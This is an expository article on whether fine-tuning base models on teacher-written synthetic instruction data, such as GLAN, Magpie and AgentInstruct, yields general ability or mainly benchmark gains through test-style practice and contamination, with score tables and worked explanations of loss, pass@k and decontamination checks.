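# Whether synthetic instruction data from a stronger model improves benchmark scores without task-specific training data

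## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Developers first train a large language model to continue text, using a very large body of writing. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model can often continue an exam paper or a piece of code correctly, but it does not reliably respond to a question by answering it. To correct this, developers train it further on instruction data, which consists of requests or questions paired with responses. Writing these pairs by hand takes time and money, and many developers now have another language model write them. The model that writes this synthetic data is called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student. Researchers disagree about whether the student becomes more capable in general or mainly better at tests.

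In *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) report that their method, GLAN, produced strong results in mathematics, coding, logical reasoning and academic exams "without using task-specific training data of these tasks", a claim others can test. GLAN starts from a list of the fields of human knowledge and uses OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to write homework questions and answers across all of them. Li, Dong and colleagues generated 10 million pairs, filtered them, and used the filtered set to train Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. The version published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the claim but adds the caveat that they had tested the method mainly on exam-style benchmarks.

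Collecting a stronger model's answers can give a developer's model broad ability if the gain is general, but mostly raises its scores if the gain comes from test practice or leaked questions. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report from November, a US official says Washington sees industrial-scale use of American models' output as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

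### How a student learns from a teacher's text

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the base model's training on the question–response pairs. The student works through each pair one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at every position it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. For a question x and a response with tokens y₁ to y_T, training adjusts the student to reduce this loss:

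L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T

The loss is small when the student assigns high probability to the tokens the teacher wrote. The sum covers only the response, as in Li and colleagues' work, so the student is trained to answer homework questions but not directly trained to write them. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, instead computed the loss over all training tokens.

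Many responses contain a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the written intermediate steps before the answer. The loss applies to these steps as much as to the answer. GPT-3.5 writes them by default, as Li and colleagues point out, so their student model was trained on many worked solutions.

Training a student model on a teacher model's output is called distillation, and the term covers two procedures. A developer who has only the teacher's text can train the student on a single token at each position, such as "8" after "4 × 2 =". A developer who also has the teacher's token probabilities can train the student to match the whole distribution, in which "8" might have a probability of 97% and particular alternatives share the rest. Probabilities carry more information per token, but companies that sell access to a model seldom release them in full. GLAN uses text. Its developers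 sent questions to GPT-3.5 and collected the answers.

### What the benchmarks ask

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks have a training split, which developers may train on, and a test split, which they should not train on. Li and colleagues base their claim about mathematics, coding, logic and exams on seven benchmarks.

- GSM8K consists of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues divided it into 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems.
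- MATH contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in subjects from prealgebra to precalculus. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, assigned 7,500 to training and 5,000 to testing.
- HumanEval gives a model the opening line and description of a Python function and asks for the code, which must pass a set of automatic tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote its 164 problems by hand for evaluation, with no training split.
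- MBPP asks for short Python programs that an entry-level programmer could write. Of its 974 tasks, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, used 374 for fine-tuning and 500 for testing.
- BIG-Bench Hard collects 23 tasks on which no language model of the time beat the average human rater, 6,511 questions in all by the count in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The tasks include logical deduction, word sorting and causal judgement. It has no training split.
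- ARC holds 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school tests, mostly for ages 8 to 13. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, put the questions that defeated two simple algorithms into a Challenge set and the rest into an Easy set. The training split has 3,370 questions. (The ARC-AGI puzzles are a separate test.)
- MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with multiple-choice questions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, provided 14,079 test questions, 1,540 for validation and five per subject as examples for prompts, but no training split.

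Li and colleagues treat only GSM8K, MATH and ARC as having training sets, but MBPP has one too. Austin and colleagues gained about 10 percentage points at most model sizes by fine-tuning on its 374 problems. The GLAN filter removed matches with benchmark training sets "if any", so it may well have covered MBPP, but Li and colleagues' later check for exposure to training data did not.

Leading models have largely solved all of these tests. In 2021, the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) says that by early 2025 the strongest models exceeded 90% on BIG-Bench Hard and developers had stopped reporting scores on it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds MMLU scores above 90 for several frontier models, but no results for GPT-5.6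 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models approach its ceiling and their scores no longer differ reliably. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in the study were saturated.

A controlled comparison of training data suffers little if the strongest models already score near the maximum on the benchmark. A researcher who trains the same small base model on two datasets needs a test on which that model has room to improve. Mistral 7B, for example, started at 10.0% on MATH. Old benchmarks therefore stay in use. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on training data for agents that operate a computer terminal, checks its training tasks for overlap with tests that include GSM8K and MATH-500. The drawback of old public tests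 is that their questions have had years to spread.

### What "without task-specific training data" can mean

The phrase has at least three readings, and each excludes more data than the one above it in this table.

| What the developers leave out | What the training data may still contain | What a gain on GSM8K can no longer come from |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from the training split | Rewrites of those examples, and new problems in the same style | Study of the training split itself |
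| Those examples and anything built from them | New problems in the same style, written independently | Study of the split or of variations on it |
| All of that and anything resembling the task | Other subjects and other kinds of question | Any practice on grade-school word problems |

Each version of the claim in the table is stronger than the one above it because it leaves fewer ordinary explanations for the gain. If the developers left out only the training split, the student could still have practised on a million close imitations of its problems. But if the student's score rises without training on anything like a word problem, something must have carried over from other material.

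*TinyGSM* (2023) presents a dataset of GSM8K-style word problems with Python solutions, all written by GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on it raised the GSM8K test score of Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, from 44.6% to 68.2%. A developer could leave every original GSM8K problem out of such a dataset and still have data made for that benchmark.

GLAN is designed to meet the weakest reading, and does so as far as its filter works. Li and colleagues removed pairs containing questions from the benchmarks' test or training sets (decontamination), and they contrast their model with Orca 2, MetaMath and WizardMath, whose developers did use such training sets. The middle reading is also plausible because GLAN generates questions from a list of subjects and needs no benchmark examples, although the teacher model could still reproduce problems from its own training. The strictest reading looks doubtful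 because GLAN generates homework questions in every discipline, including mathematics, and 10 million of them probably include many arithmetic word problems.

### Where a gain can come from

One GSM8K problem printed in Cobbe and colleagues' paper shows how the same improvement can arise in different ways. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The four batches make 96 cookies, so each person gets six. Suppose a base model gets this wrong and the student gets it right after SFT.

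The most interesting possibility is general transfer, which is a gain that better prompting of the base model would not have produced, on tasks that don't closely resemble the training data. For example, the student might train on chemistry exercises, with no stories about baking or sharing, and learn from dilution problems how to convert a quantity from one unit to another. It might then correctly convert dozens of cookies to individual cookies, which the base model could not do under any prompt.

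Elicitation would produce the same score. In this example, the base model already reaches the correct answer, six, when its prompt includes a few worked solutions, but gives only a wrong number when it receives the question alone. SFT on responses with written steps makes it write steps every time, so its score rises although it has learned no new arithmetic. Writing out the steps can have a large effect. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports gains from prompts with worked steps, without any further training, and the largest arithmetic gain was on GSM8K with Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model. Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they fine-tuned it to give the answer with no steps.

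One way to look for ability that a base model already has is to let it try many times. The measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n answers per problem, with n at least as large as k, counting the c correct ones, and averaging this quantity over all problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen answers include no correct one. With 10 correct answers out of 200, pass@1 is 5% and pass@100 exceeds 99.9%. The code model Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Training that only made correct answers more frequent could therefore raise the single-sample score substantially.

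The student model may also have trained on new problems that resemble the benchmark's. Its data might include thousands of word problems in which a baker divides five trays of a dozen rolls among 15 neighbours, or a coach hands out water bottles. None of these comes from GSM8K, but they all train the skill that GSM8K tests, in the same format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) named this practice "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish it from leakage and do not consider it malpractice, but they object that it distorts comparisons, since one model can outscore another because its developers gave it more of this training.

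Leakage means that the content of test items has entered the training data. Another problem printed by Cobbe and colleagues shows how this can affect a score. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink three sodas each, two drink four each and one drinks five. That makes 22, which leaves 14 of the 36, but the reference solution adds a stray 3 and gives 11. If this were a test item, a student that had trained on a copy could answer 11 and be marked correct, while a student that reasoned correctly would be marked wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors.

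A leaked item need not be an exact copy. A semantic duplicate changes the wording of a problem but keeps the method of solution, for example by replacing Tina with Omar and soda with juice. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists paraphrase among the known routes of contamination, because filters that match strings of text miss it, and also mentions datasets derived from benchmarks.

These sources can combine. A set of imitation GSM8K problems with written solutions gives the student practice and also teaches it to write out its steps, and the test score doesn't separate the two effects. Researchers therefore add a control benchmark, which tests the same ability in a different form. If GSM8K improves and the control does not, the result is shallow generalization, meaning the student handles unseen items of one benchmark and little beyond it. A rise on both tests is more encouraging, but elicitation could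 also produce it, since writing out the steps would help with almost any arithmetic.

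## How broad instruction data is made without benchmark examples

Most methods for generating instruction data begin with some examples and have a language model write more like them. The examples need not come from a benchmark, but they largely determine which subjects the finished dataset covers. GLAN is meant to avoid this limitation by starting from a list of subjects.

### Growing a dataset from seeds

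*Self-Instruct* (Wang et al., 2022) began with a pool of 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates had written by hand, without reference to existing datasets. At each step, a program showed GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two generated earlier, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and outputs for each new instruction. The program added an instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7. (ROUGE-L scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.) This process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked instances, which the researchers used to train GPT-3 itself. One of them checked 200 examples and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable.

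Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023), rewrites existing instructions. *WizardLM* started with the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a dataset that Stanford researchers had generated from 175 human-written seeds, and used ChatGPT to rewrite them over four rounds. In each round, a program picked one of six prompts at random for each instruction. Five prompts make the instruction harder, for example by adding a constraint, demanding more reasoning steps or attaching a block of data. The sixth asks for a new instruction. A filter then rejected failed rewrites, such as those that drew a short answer containing "sorry". The process produced 250,000 instructions.

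Evol-Instruct makes instructions harder much faster than it makes them broader. Each round chose one of six prompts with equal probability, and only one of the six was meant to add breadth. If every rewrite succeeded, (5/6)⁴ or about 48% of the instructions would go through all four rounds without being rewritten by that prompt. Even that prompt requires the new instruction to "belong to the same domain" as the old one. A seed about cooking can lead to a rarer question about cooking, but no step would take it to contract law.

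Li and colleagues make the same complaint about Self-Instruct, arguing that a model shown a few examples tends to write something similar. Wang and colleagues found some evidence against this, as many of their generated instructions shared few words with the closest seed. But two instructions can share few words and still concern the same subject, so this doesn't settle how broad the coverage is. Wang and colleagues also expected most of the benefit to go to tasks that are common in pretraining text.

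This dependence on the seeds is useful to some developers. *CRAFT Your Dataset* (Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that produces training data for one chosen task. The user writes a few examples, each with a text, a question about it and the desired answer. The system converts these into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar content. It then retrieves the nearest documents from about 383 million drawn from a web crawl, Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and WikiHow. An instruction-tuned model rewrites each document as a new task in the format of the user's examples. For example, given a four-option question about epigenetics, the system retrieved a passage on proteins that shape chromosomes and turned it into a four-option question about which proteins do this.

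Ziegler and colleagues note that if the examples have single-letter answers, the answers in the dataset and from the trained model will too. A developer could therefore write a few school science questions in the style of ARC and generate thousands more without opening the ARC dataset. The resulting data would neither include nor derive from ARC's training split, but it would still be close practice for the test. Ziegler and colleagues call their data task-specific, but the same data could also be included in a large general mixture without that label.

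### From a list of disciplines to ten million answers

Li and colleagues modelled GLAN on the education system, in which educators divide knowledge into disciplines, subjects, courses and classes. They asked GPT-4 in several ways to list the fields of human knowledge and capability, and to divide these into sub-fields and disciplines. Human annotators then voted on whether to keep each entry, and rejecting a field also removed everything beneath it. The remaining 126 disciplines include mathematics, theology and surgery, as well as retail and the fishing industry. The rest of the procedure is automated.

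For each of the 126 disciplines, Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to act as an education expert and list the subjects a student should learn, with a level and some subtopics for each. For the food industry, one subject might be commercial baking. They ran this query ten times per discipline and obtained 100 to 200 subjects on average. They used a second prompt to convert each list into a machine-readable format, because asking for the format in the first prompt could make the list worse. They kept duplicates, such as calculus under both physics and mathematics, reasoning that repetition may reflect a subject's importance. Mathematics therefore makes up more of the data than it would from its own taxonomy entries alone.

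Next, GPT-4 writes a syllabus for each subject, with 10 to 30 class sessions and about five key concepts per session. For commercial baking, an early session on recipes might cover batch yield, unit conversion, ingredient ratios, cost and waste. A later one on planning might cover oven capacity, proofing time, cooling, shifts and delivery deadlines. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 for these steps because they doubted that GPT-3.5 had enough knowledge of the rarer subjects. They set the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the output is, to 1.0.

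A program then picks one or two sessions and up to five of their key concepts. GPT-4 receives this selection, the whole syllabus and an instruction to assume that the student has attended the classes up to that point. If the concepts are batch yield, oven capacity and delivery deadlines, GPT-4 might write this homework question: "A bakery must have 540 rolls baked by 7 a.m. One batch of dough makes 90 rolls. The oven holds 60 rolls and takes 20 minutes per load. How many batches does the baker need, and when must the first load go in?"

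GPT-3.5 then answers the question at a lower temperature of 0.7 to make the answer more accurate. A good response would calculate that 540 ÷ 90 = 6 batches and 540 ÷ 60 = 9 loads, that nine loads take 180 minutes, and that the first must go in at 4 a.m. Li and colleagues generated questions and answers separately because this improved quality, and they chose GPT-3.5 for the answers because it was much faster. Their procedure does not check whether answers are right. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they acknowledge that the data may contain inaccuracies and leave quality control to future work.

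The bakery question came from the food industry and was written without GSM8K in mind, but it is a multi-step arithmetic word problem quite like that benchmark's question about Beth's cookies. Such questions are probably common in the data. If the 10 million pairs were spread evenly, each discipline would have about 79,000. Mathematics and applied mathematics, which are separate entries in the taxonomy, would together have about 159,000, or 21 times the size of GSM8K's training split. This excludes the arithmetic questions in engineering, economics and baking.

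### How many different questions the syllabuses allow

GLAN relies on random combination for variety, and the number of possible combinations is easy to calculate. If a session has m key concepts, the number of ways to choose between one and five of them is

C(m, 1) + C(m, 2) + C(m, 3) + C(m, 4) + C(m, 5)

For m = 5 this is 5 + 10 + 10 + 5 + 1 = 31. These single-session selections lead to the more basic questions. For harder ones, Li and colleagues combine two sessions with m₁ and m₂ concepts and choose between two and five concepts in total. The 2024 preprint gives the number of selections as

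Σᵢ C(m₁ + m₂, i) − Σᵢ C(m₂, i), with i running from 2 to 5

With five concepts in each session, the first sum is 45 + 120 + 210 + 252 = 627 and the second is 10 + 10 + 5 + 1 = 26, which leaves 601. The formula removes the selections drawn only from the second session but keeps the 26 drawn only from the first. If a question must draw on both sessions, subtracting those 26 as well gives the correct number, 575.

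The error makes no practical difference because there are far more possible selections than the method needs. With the corrected number, a syllabus of 10 sessions, which form 45 pairs, allows 10 × 31 + 45 × 575 = 26,185 selections. A syllabus of 30 sessions allows 251,055. Even at the low end of every range, with 100 subjects per discipline and 10 sessions per subject, there are about 330 million selections, so 10 million questions would use about 3% of them.

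Different selections of concepts don't guarantee varied questions, since two selections that share four of their five concepts may well lead to nearly the same question. Every selection also stays within a syllabus that GPT-4 wrote, so anything GPT-4 left out is unlikely to appear in the questions. Nearly all the examples consist of a single question with a single answer, though Li and colleagues planned to add long documents and conversations with several turns later.

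### Training Mistral 7B on the result

Li and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the full dataset three times, in batches of 512 question–answer pairs, which required just under 60,000 updates of the model's weights. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose over the first 1,000 steps to a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and then fell gradually to zero. This peak is low compared with other work of the time. The WizardLM developers used an initial rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, nearly seven times as high, but they trained a different base model on only 70,000 instructions. GLAN's training thus consisted of many small updates, and its results don't show how much a developer would gain from a tenth of the data.

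### Requests from an empty template

GLAN still needs a person to approve a list of topics. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes that step. An instruction-tuned chat model receives every conversation in a fixed template, in which one marker opens the user's turn and another opens the assistant's. *Magpie* gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because the model works by continuing text, it writes what usually follows that marker, a user's request. *Magpie* then sends this request back to the model in the normal way and saves the answer.

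Two of Meta's open models generated the instruction-response pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced 3 million at about $0.12 per thousand, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct produced 1 million at about $1.10 per thousand. Over half of the larger model's requests were for information, and the next most common kinds were creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics.

It is a little surprising that this works, because developers often leave the request out of the loss during fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues did. Xu and colleagues report that their method produces good requests even from models trained this way, and they suspect an "implicit memorization of instruction distributions". If they are right, Magpie does have seeds, which are the instruction data that Meta used. Its coverage would follow that data much as Alpaca's follows its 175 tasks, but outsiders can't inspect Meta's data because it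 was never published.

### Tasks from raw documents

*AgentInstruct* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2024) gets its variety from existing textbook chapters, web pages and code files. Each document goes through a series of "agents", which are language models with particular roles and sometimes tools such as a search engine or calculator. The first agents convert the document into a form that suits a certain kind of task, the next group writes the task, and the last group makes it harder.

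One example starts with a web article about uric acid. An agent rewrites it as a short argument that high uric acid may increase the risk of heart disease. A second agent, which specializes in one of 43 types of reading question, writes a question asking which of five statements would most strengthen the argument. Two more agents then make the question trickier. One suggests adding an option that only seems to support the argument, and the other rewrites the options to include a placebo-controlled trial and a cross-sectional study.

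Mitra and colleagues built such procedures for 17 skills, including coding, tool use, creative writing and text classification, and generated about 22 million pairs. They added 3.8 million pairs from earlier datasets and trained Mistral 7B, the base model Li and colleagues also used, for three epochs to produce Orca-3. Training took about 200 hours on 152 Nvidia A100 processors. They also trained a comparison model, Orca-2.5, on the 3.8 million older pairs alone, so comparing the two models gives an estimate of what the new pairs contributed.

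### Where the tests can still get in

None of these three methods needs a benchmark question as input, but benchmark content, or the designers' knowledge of the benchmarks, can still influence the data in several ways.

The model that writes the data may have memorized benchmark examples and could reproduce them. GSM8K, MATH and ARC had been public for years when Li and colleagues used GPT-4 for GLAN, and its training text may have included them. A prompt about ratios and unit conversion could then lead GPT-4 to reproduce a known problem, perhaps with other names and numbers, and the GLAN filter could miss it. The risk is more direct with Magpie, at least if Xu and colleagues are right about memorization. If Meta's instruction data contained benchmark training problems, the requests that Llama writes may resemble them.

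Reused data can also contain benchmark content. Mitra and colleagues' statement that they used no benchmark data as seeds applies only to the 22 million new pairs. The 3.8 million older pairs include data from Orca 2, whose developers used benchmark training sets, as Li and colleagues point out. Orca-3's lead over Orca-2.5 is therefore better evidence of general transfer than its scores alone.

The choice of subjects is harder to object to, because any serious list of human disciplines, even one made without a benchmark in mind, will include mathematics, physics and computer science. But GLAN copies the structure of formal education, and MMLU, ARC and GSM8K all test school or university subjects, so its data will partly match what they cover. Data generated from a taxonomy of what people ask chatbots to do would presumably match less well, and it would be interesting to see how a model trained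 on it compares.

Format is a bigger concern, especially for AgentInstruct. Multiple-choice questions are one of the 17 skills it covers. Mitra and colleagues explain its reading tasks using question types from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, such as finding an assumption or strengthening an argument. They later tested the model on LSAT sections. On logical reasoning, Orca-3 scored 63.1%, compared with 43.5% for Orca-2.5. Mitra and colleagues say they wanted to teach a capability and not to optimize for a benchmark, and there is no reason to doubt it. But a student model that has answered many "which of the following most strengthens the argument" questions has practised for the LSAT, even if it has never seen an LSAT question, so the 20-point gain can't show how much better it has become at judging arguments in general.

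Finally, developers can change the data after seeing benchmark scores, as Xu and colleagues report doing. Their first models did poorly on reasoning benchmarks, which they attributed to the small share of reasoning tasks in the data. They generated 150,000 more instructions in mathematics, code and reasoning by telling the model beforehand what kind of chatbot it was, and added them to 300,000 general ones. The GSM8K score of their Llama-3-8B student rose from 47.9% to 63.1%. They say this shows how easily the method can produce "task-specific instruction data". The procedure used no GSM8K problems, but a GSM8K score influenced which instructions they generated.

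GLAN would allow the same thing. Li and colleagues advertise that a developer can add a skill by adding one entry to the taxonomy, without regenerating the rest. Nothing in their account suggests that they added entries to raise particular scores, but a developer who did so could still truthfully claim not to have used the benchmarks' training sets.

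## Benchmark gains and failures after training on broad data

After training on GLAN's homework questions, Mistral 7B scored higher on all seven benchmarks, but it gained 37 points on GSM8K and less than one on MMLU. The table compares the scores Li and colleagues report, in percent, with those of MetaMath and WizardMath, two other models fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. Their developers made the fine-tuning data from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH.

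| Benchmark | Mistral 7B | GLAN | Change | MetaMath | WizardMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.4 | 80.8 | +37.4 | 77.7 | 83.2 |
| MATH | 10.0 | 32.7 | +22.7 | 28.2 | 33.0 |
| HumanEval | 28.0 | 48.8 | +20.8 | 35.4 | 51.2 |
| MBPP | 50.2 | 57.6 | +7.4 | 48.6 | 54.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 56.1 | 60.7 | +4.6 | 55.7 | 58.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.9 | 81.1 | +27.2 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| MMLU | 62.3 | 62.9 | +0.6 | 61.0 | 60.3 |

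Leaving out the training sets hurt GLAN little in mathematics. WizardMath scores 2.4 points higher than GLAN on GSM8K and 0.3 higher on MATH, and MetaMath scores lower than GLAN on both. On GSM8K, GLAN also beat GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers it was trained on. But *MAmmoTH2* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists 10 million pairs for GLAN, against 96,000 for WizardMath and 395,000 for MetaMath. If the version of WizardMath in the table was trained on those 96,000 pairs, GLAN used about 100 times as many examples to reach a similar score.

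GLAN's coding gain is less distinctive. WizardMath solved four more of HumanEval's 164 problems than GLAN, although its developers were aiming at mathematics, and Mistral's instruction-tuned model, Mistral Instruct, scored 46.7%. The models may have learned something simple from these very different datasets, such as returning a complete function when the prompt asks for one, though MetaMath's data had much less effect. On GSM8K, however, Mistral Instruct scored 24.4%, well below the base model, so learning to follow instructions does not by itself produce GLAN's gain in mathematics.

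The reported ARC-Challenge gain is probably larger than the real improvement, because Li and colleagues scored the base model and GLAN by different methods. Yue and colleagues measured the same base model at 74.2%, using a prompt with eight worked examples.

Li and colleagues also checked whether benchmark training sets had entered the data despite their filter. A model trained on a benchmark's training split should have a lower loss on that split than on the test split, so they compared the two. On GSM8K, GLAN's loss was 2.15 on the training split and 2.17 on the test split, a relative difference of 0.9%. The difference for the Orca 2 model was 11.4%, and *Orca 2* (2023) confirms that its data included GSM8K's training split, so the check can detect such training on GSM8K. It is less sensitive on MATH, where Orca 2's difference was only 2.5% even though its developers had used that training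 split too. It also can't detect training on new problems in a benchmark's style, which would lower both losses about equally.

Outside exams, GLAN's advantage was small. IFEval consists of about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check. GLAN followed every instruction in 34.0% of them, compared with 32.0% for Mistral Instruct and 53.8% for GPT-3.5. With so few prompts, the two-point lead over Mistral Instruct could easily be due to chance.

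### Calculation and recall

GLAN's overall MMLU score rose by only 0.6 points, although its score in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) rose from 52.0% to 60.1%. Its scores fell from 56.5% to 54.9% in the humanities, from 73.3% to 71.8% in the social sciences, and from 70.1% to 68.6% in the remaining subjects, such as business and health. These changes add up to the overall gain if STEM makes up about 22% of the questions.

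Li and colleagues suggest that worked steps explain the difference. GLAN learned from GPT-3.5's answers to write out these steps even for multiple-choice questions, which helps when a question requires several calculations. Li and colleagues suspect that writing steps may introduce errors when a question depends on remembering one fact, as history questions more often do.

Some of their other results fit this account. They built a test of 6,300 held-out questions, 50 from each of GLAN's 126 disciplines, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10. GLAN's average lead over Mistral Instruct was 2.48 points in the formal sciences, which include mathematics, 1.23 in the natural sciences, 0.25 in the humanities and 0.21 in the social sciences. The questions came from the same process as the training data, so they favour GLAN in every field, but that doesn't explain why its lead varied so much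 between fields.

The gain on BIG-Bench Hard was only 4.6 points, which also seems to fit the idea that GLAN's main advantage was writing out steps. Li and colleagues used prompts with three worked examples for this benchmark, which would have led the base model to write steps too and so reduced that advantage.

The results of Yue and colleagues make this reading doubtful. They built a dataset called WebInstruct from questions already on the web. They trained a simple text classifier on 100,000 exam problems from educational websites and used it to find 18 million similar documents. The open model Qwen-72B extracted about 5 million question-answer pairs from these documents. Qwen-72B and a Mixtral model then cleaned up the pairs and wrote any missing steps, producing 10 million pairs for training. Yue and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on these pairs and report few-shot results with worked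 steps for both the base model and the trained model.

GSM8K still rose from 36.2% to 68.4%, MATH from 11.2% to 36.7%, and MMLU's science and mathematics subjects from 50.1% to 62.4%. The base model's prompt included examples of how to write steps, so the student's advantage must go beyond knowing how to write them. For example, it may make fewer mistakes in the steps or know more of the methods. BIG-Bench Hard rose by only 2.9 points. Its word-sorting and logic puzzles are less like school exams than the other tests are, so its small gain in both studies may reflect the subject matter of the training data more than the prompt.

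Yue and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on parts of their data. The science part raised the MMLU science and mathematics score from 51.4% to 58.9%, while the mathematics part left it almost unchanged at 51.6%. The mathematics pairs probably contain at least as many worked steps as the science pairs, so the subject of the questions also mattered. Training in one subject can still sometimes help in another.

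Li and colleagues' explanation also assumes that writing out steps harms recall, but they don't report testing this directly by having GLAN answer the humanities questions with and without steps. MetaMath and WizardMath also lost one or two points on MMLU, and Li and colleagues note that earlier models mostly picked the most probable option without writing anything. A small loss of facts during fine-tuning could therefore explain GLAN's decline in the humanities just as well.

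### Results with some benchmark data left in

The WebInstruct models may have been trained on some of MATH's training problems, although Yue and colleagues describe all their tests of the models as held-out. They made no training examples from the benchmarks, and they removed web pages that shared a run of ten words with a benchmark question or answer, but they do not specify whether this filter covered the training splits. Educational websites often post competition problems like those in MATH, along with solutions.

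Yue and colleagues trained the later "Plus" versions of their models further on public datasets, including an expanded version of MetaMath's, so these versions clearly fail the requirement to exclude task-specific training data for mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter Plus model scored 84.7% on GSM8K and 45.0% on MATH, and they label both benchmarks as not held out. The relevant scores are therefore the earlier model's 68.4% on GSM8K and 36.7% on MATH.

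Mitra and colleagues report that AgentInstruct improved the GSM8K score by 54% relative to Mistral Instruct, a gain of 29 percentage points. Orca-2.5, the comparison model trained without the generated pairs, had already achieved most of that gain. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Benchmark | Mistral Instruct | Orca-2.5 | Orca-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.1 | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| MMLU | 58.6 | 60.3 | 70.0 |
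| BIG-Bench Hard | 44.7 | 48.6 | 61.8 |
| ARC | 82.7 | 86.4 | 92.5 |
| AGIEval | 40.5 | 42.7 | 56.8 |
| GPQA | 29.5 | 27.7 | 28.1 |

AGIEval collects questions from exams such as the SAT and LSAT, and GPQA contains 448 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

Orca-2.5 and Orca-3 were both trained on older pairs that include the Orca 2 data and samples from MetaMath. *Orca 2* describes GSM8K as "in-domain", so Orca-3's 83.1% on that benchmark is a result with task-specific training data. Adding the generated pairs raised the score by 8.8 points over what the older data had achieved.

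On MMLU, by contrast, most of the gain over Mistral Instruct came from the generated pairs. Orca-2.5 was only 1.7 points ahead, and the pairs added another 9.6. That is much more than GLAN's 0.6, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. GLAN's gain is measured from the base model, while the 9.6 points are measured from Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned model whose 60.3% is below the 62.3% that Li and colleagues list for the base. Mitra and colleagues also trained Orca-3 specifically on multiple-choice questions, let each model answer freely, and used GPT-4 to identify the chosen option.

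GPQA scores barely changed. All three models scored only slightly above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so the generated data didn't help with questions that require graduate-level knowledge.

A medical test from the same study separates stored knowledge from a learned procedure better than MMLU does. Mitra and colleagues generated examples of answering questions from retrieved documents, using no medical sources for that part of the data, then tested the models on five sets of medical questions with and without documents. The documents in one set, PubMedQA, contain information that the models mostly lack. Without documents, Orca-3 scored 27.8% and Orca-2.5 scored 29.6%. With documents, Orca-3 scored 58.2% and Orca-2.5 scored 19.0%. The training had taught Orca-3 to use documents in a field that this part of its data didn't cover, without teaching it the medical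 facts. This is fairly good evidence of general transfer in a skill that exams rarely test. The contrast is weaker across all five sets, because the average score without documents also rose, from 51.9% for Orca-2.5 to 56.2% for Orca-3.

### Imitating ChatGPT from shared conversations

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues came to a much more negative conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023). They asked whether developers could copy ChatGPT's abilities by training open models on its answers. They collected about 50,000 dialogues from ShareGPT, a website where users posted their ChatGPT conversations. They added about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from chatbots on Discord, a messaging service.

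The resulting dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, was broad by their measure. They compared each user's request with the most similar other request, using BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences. Similarity averaged 8%, compared with 61% in an older instruction dataset of similar size. The largest group of requests, at 31%, asked for a piece of writing or other generated text. About 16% concerned coding, and another 16% were general questions.

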